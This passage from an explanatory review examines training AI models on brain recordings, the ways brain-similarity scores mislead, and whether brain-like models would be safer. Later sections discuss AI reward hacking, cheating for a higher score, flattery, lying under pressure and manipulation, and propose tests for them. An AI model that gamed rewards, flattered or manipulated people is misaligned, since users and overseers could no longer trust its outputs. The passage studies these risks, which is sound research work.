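All these projects had very little data for each judgement. A story produces a new brain image every two seconds, but a logic problem produces one usable response. Xiao's team fitted each readout to about 35 problems, although the activity of one layer in a model like Mistral-7B consists of 4,096 numbers. With so few examples, ridge regression can build its weights only by combining the model's own activity patterns on those problems, and the recordings determine only how it combines them. This may be why random data, which combine the same patterns arbitrarily, gave part of the benefit.

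Another problem is that fMRI measures a slow blood response. Most participants answered within one to three seconds, so all the steps of their reasoning merge into one signal, which is poorly suited to training models that write out their reasoning step by step. A preliminary analysis in *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) compared such a model with people playing a video game. The model's written reasoning correlated with brain activity at 0.012, compared with 0.031 for its final answer. The reason is unclear, and may have more to do with the length of the text than with its content.

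It is also hard to isolate reasoning from the other things people do during a task. Xiao's team chose voxels that were more active while people judged the conclusion than while they read the premises. But people judging a conclusion also read it, remember the premises, choose an answer and press a button. Some of the chosen voxels came from the precentral gyrus, which helps control movement. If each button stood for one answer, activity there could reveal the correct answer, because the researchers used only people who had answered correctly. This can't easily explain the whole gain, since using the answers themselves as targets didn't help.

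Recordings of moral judgement have the same problem. To judge an accidental harm, a person has to read the scenario, imagine what happened, work out what someone knew and choose a rating. A better comparison would use the same scenarios twice, asking people once to judge the action and once to answer a factual question about it. Both tasks require reading, so the difference between the two recordings would reflect moral judgement more closely.

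Even a perfect recording of moral judgement wouldn't show whether the judgement was good, since someone who excuses a cruel act may use the same brain regions as someone who condemns it. Researchers can leave out the recordings of people who got a logic problem wrong, but with moral scenarios they would first have to decide whose judgements to trust. They could then train the model on those people's ratings without scanning anyone.

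Policzer and colleagues note that a model that better understands what people think and feel could help in therapy, but could also manipulate people more effectively.

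## How a brain-similarity score can mislead

A model's alignment score can rise for reasons that have little to do with what researchers hoped it would learn. For example, a speech model might get better at tracking how fast someone talks, which affects the listener's brain activity, without representing meaning any better. Training on the score makes this more likely. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A network that has never trained on brain recordings can score well only through features it learned for some other purpose. Once the score is part of the loss, gradient descent changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss, whether or not the researchers wanted that change.

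### Optimising the score directly

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, took this to an extreme by leaving out the model. They started with a table of random numbers the same size as a recording from a monkey's brain, then adjusted the numbers by gradient descent until the table's similarity to the recording was close to the maximum of 1. As they did so, they checked whether a simple classifier could read information about the monkey's task from the table. They did this for five sets of recordings and several similarity measures.

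In one experiment, monkeys watched a cloud of coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. A classifier can identify from the real recording which of the two mattered on a given trial. When the researchers optimised artificial data to score highly on CKA or plain linear regression, the data scored close to 1 but still contained less of this information than the recording. A ridge penalty and held-out test data didn't reliably solve the problem for regression.

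Some similarity scores can be high even when the weaker patterns of activity in a recording are missed, because a few dominant patterns account for most of the variation. Optimising centred kernel alignment (CKA) or regression scores captured the dominant patterns first, and the weaker ones only when the score was already very high. Optimising angular Procrustes, which rotates one set of responses to fit the other as closely as possible and then measures the remaining angle between them, captured the weaker patterns much earlier.

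What counts as a good score depends on both the similarity measure and the recordings. In one set of recordings, the artificial data contained 90 percent of the task information at scores ranging from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With angular Procrustes, a score of 0.5 may be good for that set, but another set required more than 0.8.

### A score of 0.99 without the difference between a wolf and a dog

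A similarity measure can miss a weak pattern. Suppose the brain's response to each of four pictures, showing a wolf, a dog, a teapot and a kettle, consists of two numbers. The first separates the animals from the kitchenware. The second is smaller and separates the wolf from the dog and the teapot from the kettle.

| Picture | Brain | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Dog | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |
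| Teapot | (−3, 1) | (−3, 0) |
| Kettle | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) |

The model has learned the first distinction but not the second, so it represents the wolf and the dog identically. In the brain's responses, the squares of the first number add up to 36 and those of the second to 4. The scores are:

- CKA: 36² / (√(36² + 4²) × 36) = 0.99
- Linear regression: 36 / 40 = 0.90 of the variance explained
- Angular Procrustes: the cosine is 36 / √(40 × 36) = 0.95, which is an angle of 18 degrees, so the score is 1 − 18/90 = 0.80

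CKA gives the highest score because it squares the variances. The first number has nine times the variance of the second, so it counts 81 times as much. Cloos and colleagues derived this quadratic dependence mathematically and confirmed it on all five sets of recordings.

If researchers trained this model to maximize CKA, learning to tell animals from kitchenware would bring the score to 0.99. Learning to tell the wolf from the dog could add less than 0.01, even though that distinction matters more to someone deciding whether to pet the animal.

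A real network has less freedom than a table of numbers, because it has to compute its activity from the stimulus. A task loss would also force it to keep any distinctions the task requires. The experiment therefore shows that a high score doesn't guarantee the right information, but it doesn't show how often brain-tuned networks lack that information. In the recordings where the researchers optimised pairs of measures together, a high angular Procrustes score always came with a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could come with a much lower angular Procrustes score. Reporting angular Procrustes, the stricter measure, would be an easy way to expose some score gains that don't reflect the right information.

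### Predicting brain activity without understanding language

Models can score well on language recordings in other ways. Much of the debate about these recordings concerns a 2021 study in which Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of recordings. They reported that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, explained all the explainable variance in one set. They also found that models that were better at predicting the next word matched the brain better, and that even untrained models, with random weights, did surprisingly well.

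The same five researchers reanalysed those recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) and *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). They found that the 2021 study had assigned responses to the training and test sets at random. In one dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both the training and test sets. Because brain activity changes slowly, a model could then score well just by exploiting the similarity between responses recorded close together.

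To see how much this helped, the researchers built a baseline that contains no information about language. It describes each moment with numbers that are similar to those for nearby moments in the same passage and unrelated to those for other passages. With random splits, GPT2-XL didn't significantly beat this baseline on any of the three datasets. The baseline accounted for over 80 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the passages, over 50 percent in electrode recordings of people reading single sentences, and nearly all of it in fMRI recordings of stories.

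When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, the baseline's score necessarily fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's fell but stayed above it. For the passages, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers also roughly reversed. The early and late layers had matched the brain best with random splits, but now the middle layers did. A researcher who used the random splits to decide which layer to tune would probably have chosen the wrong one.

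### Sentence length, position and untrained models

Holding out whole passages doesn't remove every confound, since a new passage also has a first and last sentence. Feghhi and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the passage recordings they could predict from very simple information. The first row of the table shows GPT2-XL alone for comparison. The second row uses only sentence length and position, and each later row adds one kind of information to the row above. The score is for the best combination that includes the new information.

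| Information used for the prediction | Variance explained, experiment 1 | Variance explained, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |
| Sentence length and position | 1.34% | 3.14% |
| + a fixed list of numbers for each word | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| + which sense of the word applies | 2.60% | 3.98% |
| + sentence structure | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| + GPT2-XL | 3.19% | 4.49% |

In the first experiment, GPT2-XL predicted brain activity clearly better than simple features (sentence length, position and word meanings that ignore context). In the second, the simple features did better. Adding GPT2-XL to them improved predictions a little in both experiments, so it seems to capture something they miss. But most of its score doesn't require a model that understands sentences.

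The same features, sentence length and position, explain why untrained models do well. Even with random weights, one step in the first layer turns numbers that average zero into numbers that average slightly above zero. The researchers summed the model's activity over all the words in a sentence, so longer sentences produced larger sums. The model also adds a fixed pattern for each position in the text, which makes its activity similar for sentences at the same position. These two features accounted for at least 98 percent of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained. This removes the main reason for thinking that the architecture of these models is brain-like before training.

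When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, the link between next-word prediction and brain alignment also disappeared among models that take context into account. It remained only when they included two simpler models that represent each word the same way in every sentence. The ranking of models also depended on how the researchers turned a model's activity into one set of numbers per sentence. When they used only the activity at the last word, models that read from left to right did significantly better than models that read in both directions in 51 percent of comparisons on the passages. When they averaged or summed the activity over all words, that figure was below 10 percent.

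### How far the criticism reaches

Most of the field avoids random splits. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other language recordings and found only one that split its data randomly. Moussa and colleagues avoided a random split by testing their brain-tuned speech models on a whole story left out of training.

The reanalysed datasets are also small. Feghhi and colleagues point out that complex features may add much more when there are many hours of data per person, as in the *Moth Radio Hour* dataset, which most brain-tuning work on speech uses. Studies with longer stories and more data often find that models which predict words better also match the brain better.

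Word position can also be related to how the brain processes language. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites increases over the course of a sentence, apparently as the reader builds up its meaning. A baseline that contains only word position will predict this increase, so researchers could mistake an effect of language processing for an effect of position.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that the match between language models and brains also holds across languages, in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither how unexpected each word was nor how much a layer compressed its information explained which layers matched the brain best. It concludes that the match is more robust than researchers had thought, but less informative about whether models and brains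 compute in the same way.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, required each model to beat the best of several controls, such as random features and features shifted in time, and to pass three further kinds of test. None of the 146 cases met all these requirements. However, only 35 of his 414 prediction tests gave a positive correlation, so the models were predicting poorly to begin with. A weak but real effect can also easily lose by chance to the best of several noisy controls. His results are therefore limited evidence against studies in which models predict well.

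Permuted recordings are not a sufficient control for brain-tuning, because a model that had learned only to follow speech rate would still beat one tuned on permuted recordings. How serious this is depends on the experiment. Moussa and colleagues' models received only 16 seconds of sound at a time, so they had little information about how far into a story they were. Tuning also increased the part of Wav2vec 2.0's and HuBERT's match with language regions that speech sounds couldn't explain. Speech rate therefore can't easily account for the whole gain, but including it in the baseline would test this more directly.

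### Equal scores, different contents

Two models can predict a brain region equally well by capturing different parts of its activity. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a way to see which parts. They used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs at least three times. The method has three steps:

1. Divide one person's repeated responses into two halves and predict one half from the other. Do this for many different splits and find the patterns of activity that keep recurring in the predictions. These form the reference, and the most reliable patterns get the largest weights.
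2. Predict the same person's responses from a vision model, or from another person's brain.
3. For each reference pattern *u*, calculate the coverage ‖Qᵀu‖², where the columns of *Q* describe all the patterns that the predictions can contain. The coverage is 1 if the predictions fully include *u* and 0 if they leave it out.

In the wolf and dog example, coverage would be 1 for the pattern that separates animals from kitchenware and 0 for the pattern that separates the wolf from the dog. A recovery profile lists these values for all the reference patterns.

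As a baseline, the researchers predicted one person's brain responses from another's. Average coverage was 0.96 for the most reliable pattern and 0.87 over the top ten. They also compared trained image networks with copies that had random weights. In 29 pairs, the trained and random networks predicted the brain almost equally well, with correlations at most 0.01 apart, but the trained network's average coverage was 0.149 higher. When predictions from two people's brains were almost equally accurate, their coverage differed by less than 0.035 in nine out of ten cases. Of the 29 network pairs, 23 differed by more than that, and the trained network had higher coverage in 21 of those.

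A profile also has limits. High coverage means that a pattern appears in the predictions, but the predictions can still be wrong for individual pictures. A fit that can contain more patterns will also tend to cover more of the reference, although the trained networks kept their advantage when the researchers fixed the number of patterns at two or three. The study covered only early and intermediate visual areas, and the researchers don't yet know what the individual patterns represent. Still, comparing profiles before and after brain-tuning would show whether a model had gained patterns it lacked or just fitted the dominant ones more closely.

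### When the ceiling is too low

Underestimating the noise ceiling can make a model look better than it is. In the earlier example of a voxel with a raw correlation of 0.30 and a ceiling of 0.60, the normalised score was 0.50. If researchers had estimated the ceiling at 0.40, the same model would have scored 0.75.

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, found that common methods often set the ceiling too low. These methods treat any difference between repeats as noise. But if the repeats come from different people, some of the differences are real, and an encoding model fitted to each person separately could predict them. One person may also respond differently to a story the fifth time they hear it. This problem affects the split-half formula that LeBel and colleagues used for the *Moth* recordings, although the error shrinks as the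 number of repeats grows.

The ceiling can also come out too high when a voxel's signal is weak and the recording is short. Because the formula takes a square root, researchers replace negative estimates with zero, but they keep estimates that are too high by chance, which raises the average. Moussa and colleagues selected their voxels by ceiling, using a single ten-minute story, so some voxels near their threshold may have passed by chance.

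Schrimpf and colleagues estimated the ceiling another way in their 2021 study. They predicted one person's brain activity from that of a growing number of other people and extrapolated to an infinite number. Maier and colleagues, who include Schrimpf, conclude that this method also tends to underestimate the ceiling, and they think this may explain why models often score above the estimate. GPT2-XL's score of 100 percent may therefore be partly due to a low ceiling, as well as to the random splits.

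When researchers know only a lower limit for the ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range. The bottom is the raw correlation, and the top is the raw correlation divided by the lower limit, capped at 1. In the example above, the range would be 0.30 to 0.75, which includes the correct value of 0.50.

The ceiling matters less when comparing scores from before and after brain-tuning, because both are divided by the same ceiling. If a voxel's raw correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.39, the gain is 30 percent whatever the ceiling. The ceiling matters more for claims that a model has nearly matched the brain, or that it matches one region better than another.

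### Measures that disagree

Different measures of brain similarity can rank the same models in different orders, which suggests that brain similarity is not a single property. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared the rankings of 80 models on 69 measures, mainly using data from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares vision models with the brain activity and behaviour of primates. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.198, and some pairs of neural and behavioural measures were negatively correlated.

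A model's similarity to the brain and its similarity to human behaviour are related in unpredictable ways. For example, models' ability to match human judgements of which of three pictures is the odd one out correlated more strongly with their similarity to V1 than with their similarity to later areas or their scores on other tests of behaviour. Another measure, which compares the parts of a picture that people and models rely on, had no significant correlation with any of the other measures.

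A score that combines several measures can still mislead. Brain-Score averages a model's neural and behavioural scores, but the behavioural scores vary more and so largely determine the ranking. The two highest-ranked models came 71st and 75th on the neural measures. A developer could therefore raise a model's rank without making its internal activity any more like a brain's.

Noise in each measure would also weaken the correlations, so low agreement doesn't prove that the measures capture different aspects of similarity. But Cloos and colleagues found a similar problem in small networks trained on the moving-dots task. Which networks scored as most like the monkeys' brains depended on the measure, and so did whether most of the networks beat simple baselines.

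Better performance doesn't guarantee a better match either. Ahlert and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Linsley and colleagues, who found that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tended to be worse models of monkey IT cortex. In a larger, later study, Gokce and colleagues compared more than 600 vision models and found that alignment rises with more data and computing power, then levels off. The findings may differ because the studies used different networks, recordings and measures. Researchers can't infer from either finding that a network is more brain-like because it is more accurate.

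A language model's similarity to the brain can also change separately from its ability to predict words. Hadidi and colleagues cite work in which the two rose together early in training but later stopped doing so. Merlin and Toneva deliberately made models worse at predicting brain activity while keeping their word prediction about the same.

### Checks that would expose a hollow gain

Researchers can test a higher alignment score in several ways, but each test catches only some of the problems.

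| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New people | A model that has fitted one person's quirks or noise | Anything that affects every listener, such as speech rate |
| New stimuli | Memorised responses, or neighbouring moments on both sides of the split | Features that all the stimuli share, such as a beginning and an end |
| Another recording method | Quirks of the scanner or of the blood response | Real but trivial responses to the stimulus |
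| Another measure | A gain in a few dominant patterns only | A confound that raises both measures |
| Behaviour | A closer match that makes no difference to what the model does | Improvement that comes from the extra training, not the brain data |

New test stimuli should differ from the training material in more than their content. If Ying and colleagues had tested their models only on a new season of *Friends*, they would have missed the drop on unfamiliar kinds of film. Testing against a different recording method is harder to arrange but more convincing. For example, Lu and colleagues found that their networks trained on EEG also matched other people's fMRI recordings better.

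A model that had learned to follow speech rate would pass the first three checks, because speech rate affects everyone's brain, in every story and with every recording method. Researchers can detect this by fitting one encoding model to simple features such as word rate, sentence length and position, and another to those features plus the AI model's activity. If brain-tuning has taught the AI model something beyond the simple features, the difference between the two scores should grow after tuning.

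The behavioural test has to fit the claim. Lu and Wang's fMRI-trained networks, for example, matched new people's brains better but behaved no more like people. They may still be useful to someone who wants a better model of the visual system, but not to someone who wants more human-like judgement. The test also has to target differences that the similarity measure might not detect. Sorting animals from kitchenware would not reveal the fault in the model that scored 0.99 in the example, but telling the wolf from the dog would.

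## Would a more brain-like model be safer?

A good similarity score doesn't by itself make a model safe, so the case for brain-tuning as a safety method depends on further assumptions. Mineault and colleagues start from a weakness of ordinary training, which teaches a model to copy what people write, choose or do. The model can often do this with a shortcut, such as labelling any large animal on sand a camel, but the shortcut fails on a picture of a cow on a beach. Brain recordings might carry information about how people reach an answer, so they describe brain-tuning as a form of process supervision, which trains a model on the steps that lead to an answer as well as on the answer.

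Karpov and colleagues had a similar reason for their experiment on moral judgement. They hoped that brain data would make human-like features easier for a language model to use, so that it would tend to solve problems with them. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. People cope fairly well with unfamiliar situations, cooperate, and usually understand what others mean.
2. They can do this partly because of how their brains represent the world.
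3. Brain recordings contain enough of these representations to teach them to a model.
4. A model that learns them will generalise as people do, make mistakes that people can foresee, and contain concepts that people recognise when they inspect it.
5. Such a model is less likely to cause harm.

Foreseeable mistakes matter because people plan around them. Mineault and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is as safe as human drivers overall but occasionally swerves into a yard and hits a child. They think people would reject it, since no human driver makes that kind of mistake. Recognisable concepts would make a model easier to check. If it represented "this person is mistaken" much as people do, a checker could look for that concept and see when it became active.

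### Copying representations or inferring rewards

Brain-tuning copies how a brain represents the world, not what a person wants. Mineault and colleagues treat human motives in a separate proposal. Researchers would infer the brain's reward function, a rule that says how rewarding each outcome is. They would then build the useful parts into AI systems and leave out those that lead to aggression or the pursuit of power. One possible source is dopamine neurons, which signal whether things are going better or worse than expected. In the standard model, that signal is

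δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where *r* is the reward, *V* is how much future reward the animal expects from a situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If researchers could measure δ and knew the expectations, they could solve for *r*. With γ = 1, an animal that expected 5, moved to a situation worth 3 and produced a signal of 1 must have received a reward of 1 − 3 + 5 = 3.

Real rewards are harder to infer because they change. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty person but hardly at all to someone who has just drunk, and rewards also change with age. Some depend on learning. In songbirds, dopamine neurons fire more when the bird sings better than expected, judged against its memory of a tutor's song. But rewards that fade could also be useful in AI. A system that found each extra paper clip less rewarding would have less reason to turn the world into paper clips.

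The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whose work Mineault and colleagues summarise, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and makes up about 96 percent of the brain. The steering subsystem is largely the hypothalamus and brainstem, and he argues that all human motives come ultimately from its innate drives. If he is right, most brain-tuning uses recordings from the wrong part of the brain to capture motives. Moussa and colleagues, for example, trained on recordings from auditory and language areas of the cortex. Activity there may still reflect what a listener wants, but only indirectly, because people pay more attention to what interests them.

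### Do human-like models learn better?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, tested whether models with more human-like representations of pictures learn new categories from fewer examples. They measured human-likeness using people's judgements of which pictures look alike, not brain recordings.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect a link. Imagine a teacher who describes an unfamiliar object only by answering questions such as "Is it more like a dog than a teapot?" The student places the object using its own sense of what is alike. If the two disagree on a fraction ε of such comparisons, each answer carries

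C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C.

| Agreement between teacher and student | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

A student that disagrees 90 percent of the time learns as fast as one that agrees 90 percent of the time, because the first can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with the slowest learning when the student agrees about half the time.

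Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 judgements from 1,200 people. The most human-like models learned best from a few examples, and the least human-like tended to do better than those in between. The same pattern appeared on pictures unlike the training data. The table shows the percentage that each group of five models classified correctly, for one of three measures of human-likeness.

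| Test pictures | Most human-like | Closest to average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs that fool most classifiers | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

These large differences are between small groups that also differ in other ways. Across all 491 models, with ordinary accuracy taken into account, distance from average human-likeness correlated only weakly with accuracy on these pictures (0.11 to 0.24). Human-likeness predicted about 20 percent of the variation in how well models learned from a single example. That link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which least resemble the pictures people had judged.

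The theory may not explain the curve either. It puts the bottom of the U at 50 percent agreement, but the analysis centred it on the average model. If the average model agreed with people more than half the time, which seems likely, then under the theory the least human-like models should do worse than average unless they systematically reversed human judgements. Another explanation is that the way some models are built makes them both unlike people and good at learning. Every model in the BEiT family had very low human-likeness and learned well from few examples.

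Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-likeness is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. Some models do well without it, so the claim that it isn't necessary is well supported. It is harder to establish that human-likeness is often sufficient, because the evidence is a correlation across finished models, and nobody made a model more human-like and then measured what changed.

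### Robust models and human categories

Similarity to the brain correlates only weakly with resistance to deliberate attacks. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* tested 118 vision models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that exposes weaknesses even when a model's gradients hide them. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13 percent of the variation in accuracy under attack. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7 percent under the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with accuracy under the stronger ones. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, including two that use the responses of early visual areas to textures. But the comparison covered 106 benchmarks, so some would stand out by chance, and researchers should check these results on new models.

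The same study left out seven models whose added first stage imitates V1, because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. Mineault and colleagues had listed this design among the promising results, citing a gain of 37 percentage points under a strong attack. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* suggests that earlier tests may have overestimated the design's robustness.

The relationship also depends on the brain area and the pictures shown. *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 models with human fMRI recordings. The researchers measured how much better each model handled unfamiliar pictures than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Models that were more robust to changes in texture matched early visual areas better. For later areas, a closer match was associated with robustness only when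 the people in the scanner had seen synthetic pictures. This is a problem for the safety argument because later areas represent objects and their categories, and most brain-tuning uses natural pictures.

Robustness doesn't guarantee human-like categories. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers strongly disagreed. One might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

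The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85 to 87 percent of the time. The four classifiers' scores had to average about 50 percent, because a person who disagrees with one of the two classifiers always agrees with the other. But a classifier with human-like categories would still have scored far above 50 percent.

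A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The more robust of these classifiers weren't noticeably more human-like. Reznik and colleagues point out that training against attacks only teaches a model how to treat pictures very close to natural ones, so the model learns little about how people would categorize other pictures. Someone who wants a model's mistakes to be predictable would have to test that directly.

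These comparisons between finished models are correlational. None involved training a model on brain recordings, so they can't show whether making a model more human-like would also make it more robust.

### Copying a robust teacher

Mineault and colleagues tested the transfer in a simulation, using a small artificial network in place of a brain. They trained this teacher network to resist attacks, then trained student networks on a simple dataset of artificial signals. The students learned either from the teacher's labels alone or from the labels plus the similarities in the teacher's internal activity. With the smallest training set and one of the attack strengths, accuracy under attack was as follows.

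| Training of the student | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the teacher's internal similarities | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Training a student model to copy the teacher's internal activity gave the student some of the teacher's robustness, which supports the idea behind brain-tuning. But direct training against attacks worked better, and combining the two added at most one percentage point. In another simulation, with ordinary pictures, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared as the researchers added noise to the teacher's activity. For real recordings, they suggest first removing the noise with a predictive model, as Li and colleagues did with mice.

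A similar simulation could test whether behavior transfers. Researchers could train one language model to be honest under pressure, then train a second model to match its internal activity on stories that have nothing to do with lying. If the second model became no more honest even with unlimited noise-free data, training on a few hours of fMRI from people listening to stories probably wouldn't make a model more honest either.

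### Tests of conduct

In 2024, Mineault and colleagues wrote that they had not yet seen a clear demonstration of fine-tuning on brain data that was directly relevant to AI safety. The closest attempt they cited was the experiment on moral judgement, which found no consistent benefit. Later experiments tested tuned models on grammar, sarcasm, emotion and logic. These tests measure what a model can understand or work out, but not whether it tells the truth, refuses a harmful request or avoids reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

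Researchers can test for lying or cheating only in a model that can converse or act, which a speech encoder can't do. They could tune one copy of such a model on brain recordings paired with the material that evoked them, a second on the same recordings with the pairings shuffled, and a third on people's ordinary answers to the same material. They could then give all three copies tasks where cheating would help them succeed or where a false answer would please the user. The brain data would be worth its cost only if it reduced cheating or flattery more than the people's answers did.

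Mineault and colleagues recognise this requirement and say brain data needs a use where it offers something that behaviour doesn't. One candidate is detecting mental states that people don't show, such as intent, malice or insincerity. Suppose a teacher tells a student that a weak essay is excellent. A model trained on the teacher's words learns to flatter, whereas a brain recording might show that the teacher didn't believe the praise.

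Even a perfect recording wouldn't teach the model to be honest, though. It would teach the model to represent the difference between what the teacher said and what she thought, which a skilled flatterer also needs to do. Researchers would still have to add a training signal that favours honest answers. To find the brain pattern, they would also need examples of people they already knew were being insincere, for instance because they had asked them to lie, and they could give those examples to the model directly.

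### Human flaws

People are also a questionable model for safe AI. As Mineault and colleagues acknowledge, humans wage war, favour those who resemble them and use mental shortcuts that make them easy to manipulate. Copying an admirable person, such as Gandhi, would not solve the problem. Identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy of a good person might act differently from the original in the unusual circumstances of an AI system.

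One proposal is to copy people's robust perception and ability to cooperate while leaving out known human flaws. This is plausible for perception, because researchers can record from a chosen visual area while showing simple pictures. It is harder for social abilities, because choosing a brain region doesn't separate the good uses of those abilities from the bad ones.

However, language models already learn from human writing, including its prejudice and cruelty, so human flaws are not unique to brain data. The question is whether brain-tuning makes these flaws stronger or weaker. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that models trained to represent the world as people do may reflect or even amplify social biases. Researchers could easily extend existing experiments to test a model for such biases before and after brain-tuning.

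### Ability without better conduct

Most reported benefits of brain-tuning are improvements in abilities such as recognising speech or solving logic problems. A more capable system can do more good or more harm, depending on its goals and on who uses it. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability, and it isn't obvious that brain-tuning does this.

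A defender could reply that some safety problems arise because a system misunderstands people. A system that follows the literal words of an instruction instead of what the person meant would be safer if it understood people better. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. The two know the same materials but categorize them so differently that they would struggle to explain their values to each other or draw the same lesson from an experiment. On this view, sharing a representation of the world is a first step towards sharing values.

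Better understanding of what people want is only a first step, because a swindler also understands what the victim wants. It helps most when a system already aims to do what people want but keeps misreading them. If the system has a bad aim, better understanding may just make it more effective at pursuing that aim. Researchers could test for this difference by checking whether a model tuned on brain recordings follows people's intentions better when ignoring them would earn it a higher score.

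### How much a few hours can teach

The amount of information in the recordings also limits what they can change in a model. Mineault and colleagues collected published rates for decoding information from brain activity, and the rate for text decoded from fMRI was 6.95 bits per second. At that rate, the 6.4 hours that Moussa and colleagues used for each person would carry about 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. That is about one bit for every 560 weights in a 90-million-weight speech model. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, so a person who talked for 6.4 hours would supply more than five times as much information.

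This comparison is rough because a decoding rate measures how fast a computer can read out particular information, not everything a model could learn from a recording. Mineault and colleagues think improving large models will probably take at least tens of hours of recordings from each person, and ideally hundreds.

Fine-tuning, though, only has to adjust a model that already has most of the necessary abilities, and a small amount of data may be enough for that. Pooling recordings from several individuals can also reduce how much data is needed from each new one. Mineault and colleagues cite a model of mouse vision trained on recordings of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. With only 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, it predicted the activity of that mouse's neurons as well as a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone.

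Many different models could predict a listener's brain response to a story equally well, yet behave differently when offered a reward for cheating. More hours of the same kind of recording wouldn't help researchers tell these models apart, because the recordings would contain no situation in which the models differ. This is a reason to record people playing games that involve cooperation, bargaining and ethical choices, such as *Diplomacy* or *Minecraft*, as Mineault and colleagues suggest.

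### Whose brain becomes the standard

A model tuned on human recordings usually learns from very few people: eight listeners in Moussa and colleagues' experiment, three in Moussa and Toneva's, and a single viewer in much of the work by Shao and colleagues. That may be enough to capture how people hear speech sounds or recognise objects, which most people do in similar ways, but it is far too few to represent how humanity judges a lie, an insult or a fair division of money.

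Averaging doesn't solve this. If three people's responses to a joke are 2, 2 and −1, the average is 1, which describes none of them. Sucholutsky and Griffiths likewise caution that the combined judgements of their 1,200 participants may not represent any individual. They want future work to account for individual differences, so that people can tell whose "voices, biases, and beliefs" a model has adopted.

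Researchers also shape the standard by choosing whom to include. Reznik and colleagues recruited only people aged 18 to 50 who lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. That is reasonable for a test with English labels, but the sample is narrow for defining human categories. The dataset that Karpov and colleagues used also includes recordings from autistic participants, which they left out of training. Policzer and colleagues narrowed the standard in a similar way by choosing voxels in a way that favoured responses viewers share.

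Choices like these can make the signal cleaner, but in a moral or social task they can also remove legitimate disagreement and leave the majority's response as the standard. Tuning a separate model for each person would preserve the differences, but someone would still have to decide which model to deploy. A developer could at least test whether models tuned on different people behave differently. If they do, choosing participants partly means choosing values, and the people affected by the system have reason to want a say.

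### Consent and privacy

People who volunteer for a brain scan may not expect it to train an AI system. The moral-judgement recordings that Karpov and colleagues used come from a study published in 2013, when no one could have asked the participants about tuning a language model on them. Whether their consent covers this use depends on what they agreed to. Permission to share data for research may not include permission to build a commercial product with it.

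Participants should know before their first scan that withdrawing consent is harder once training has finished. A laboratory can delete a person's files, but what the model learned from them remains in its weights. If each person has a separate model, the laboratory can delete that person's model too. If one model was trained on everyone's recordings, the laboratory might have to train it again without that person's data, and it can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

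Brain recordings can also reveal more than the study needed. Mineault and colleagues show that researchers have become much better at using fMRI to reconstruct what a person was watching. They take this as a sign that brain data could be useful for training, but it also means that a recording that is hard to interpret when shared may become easier to interpret later. Removing names gives limited protection when a study has only three or eight participants, since friends or colleagues may know who took part. Raw scans can also include the eyes and nose.

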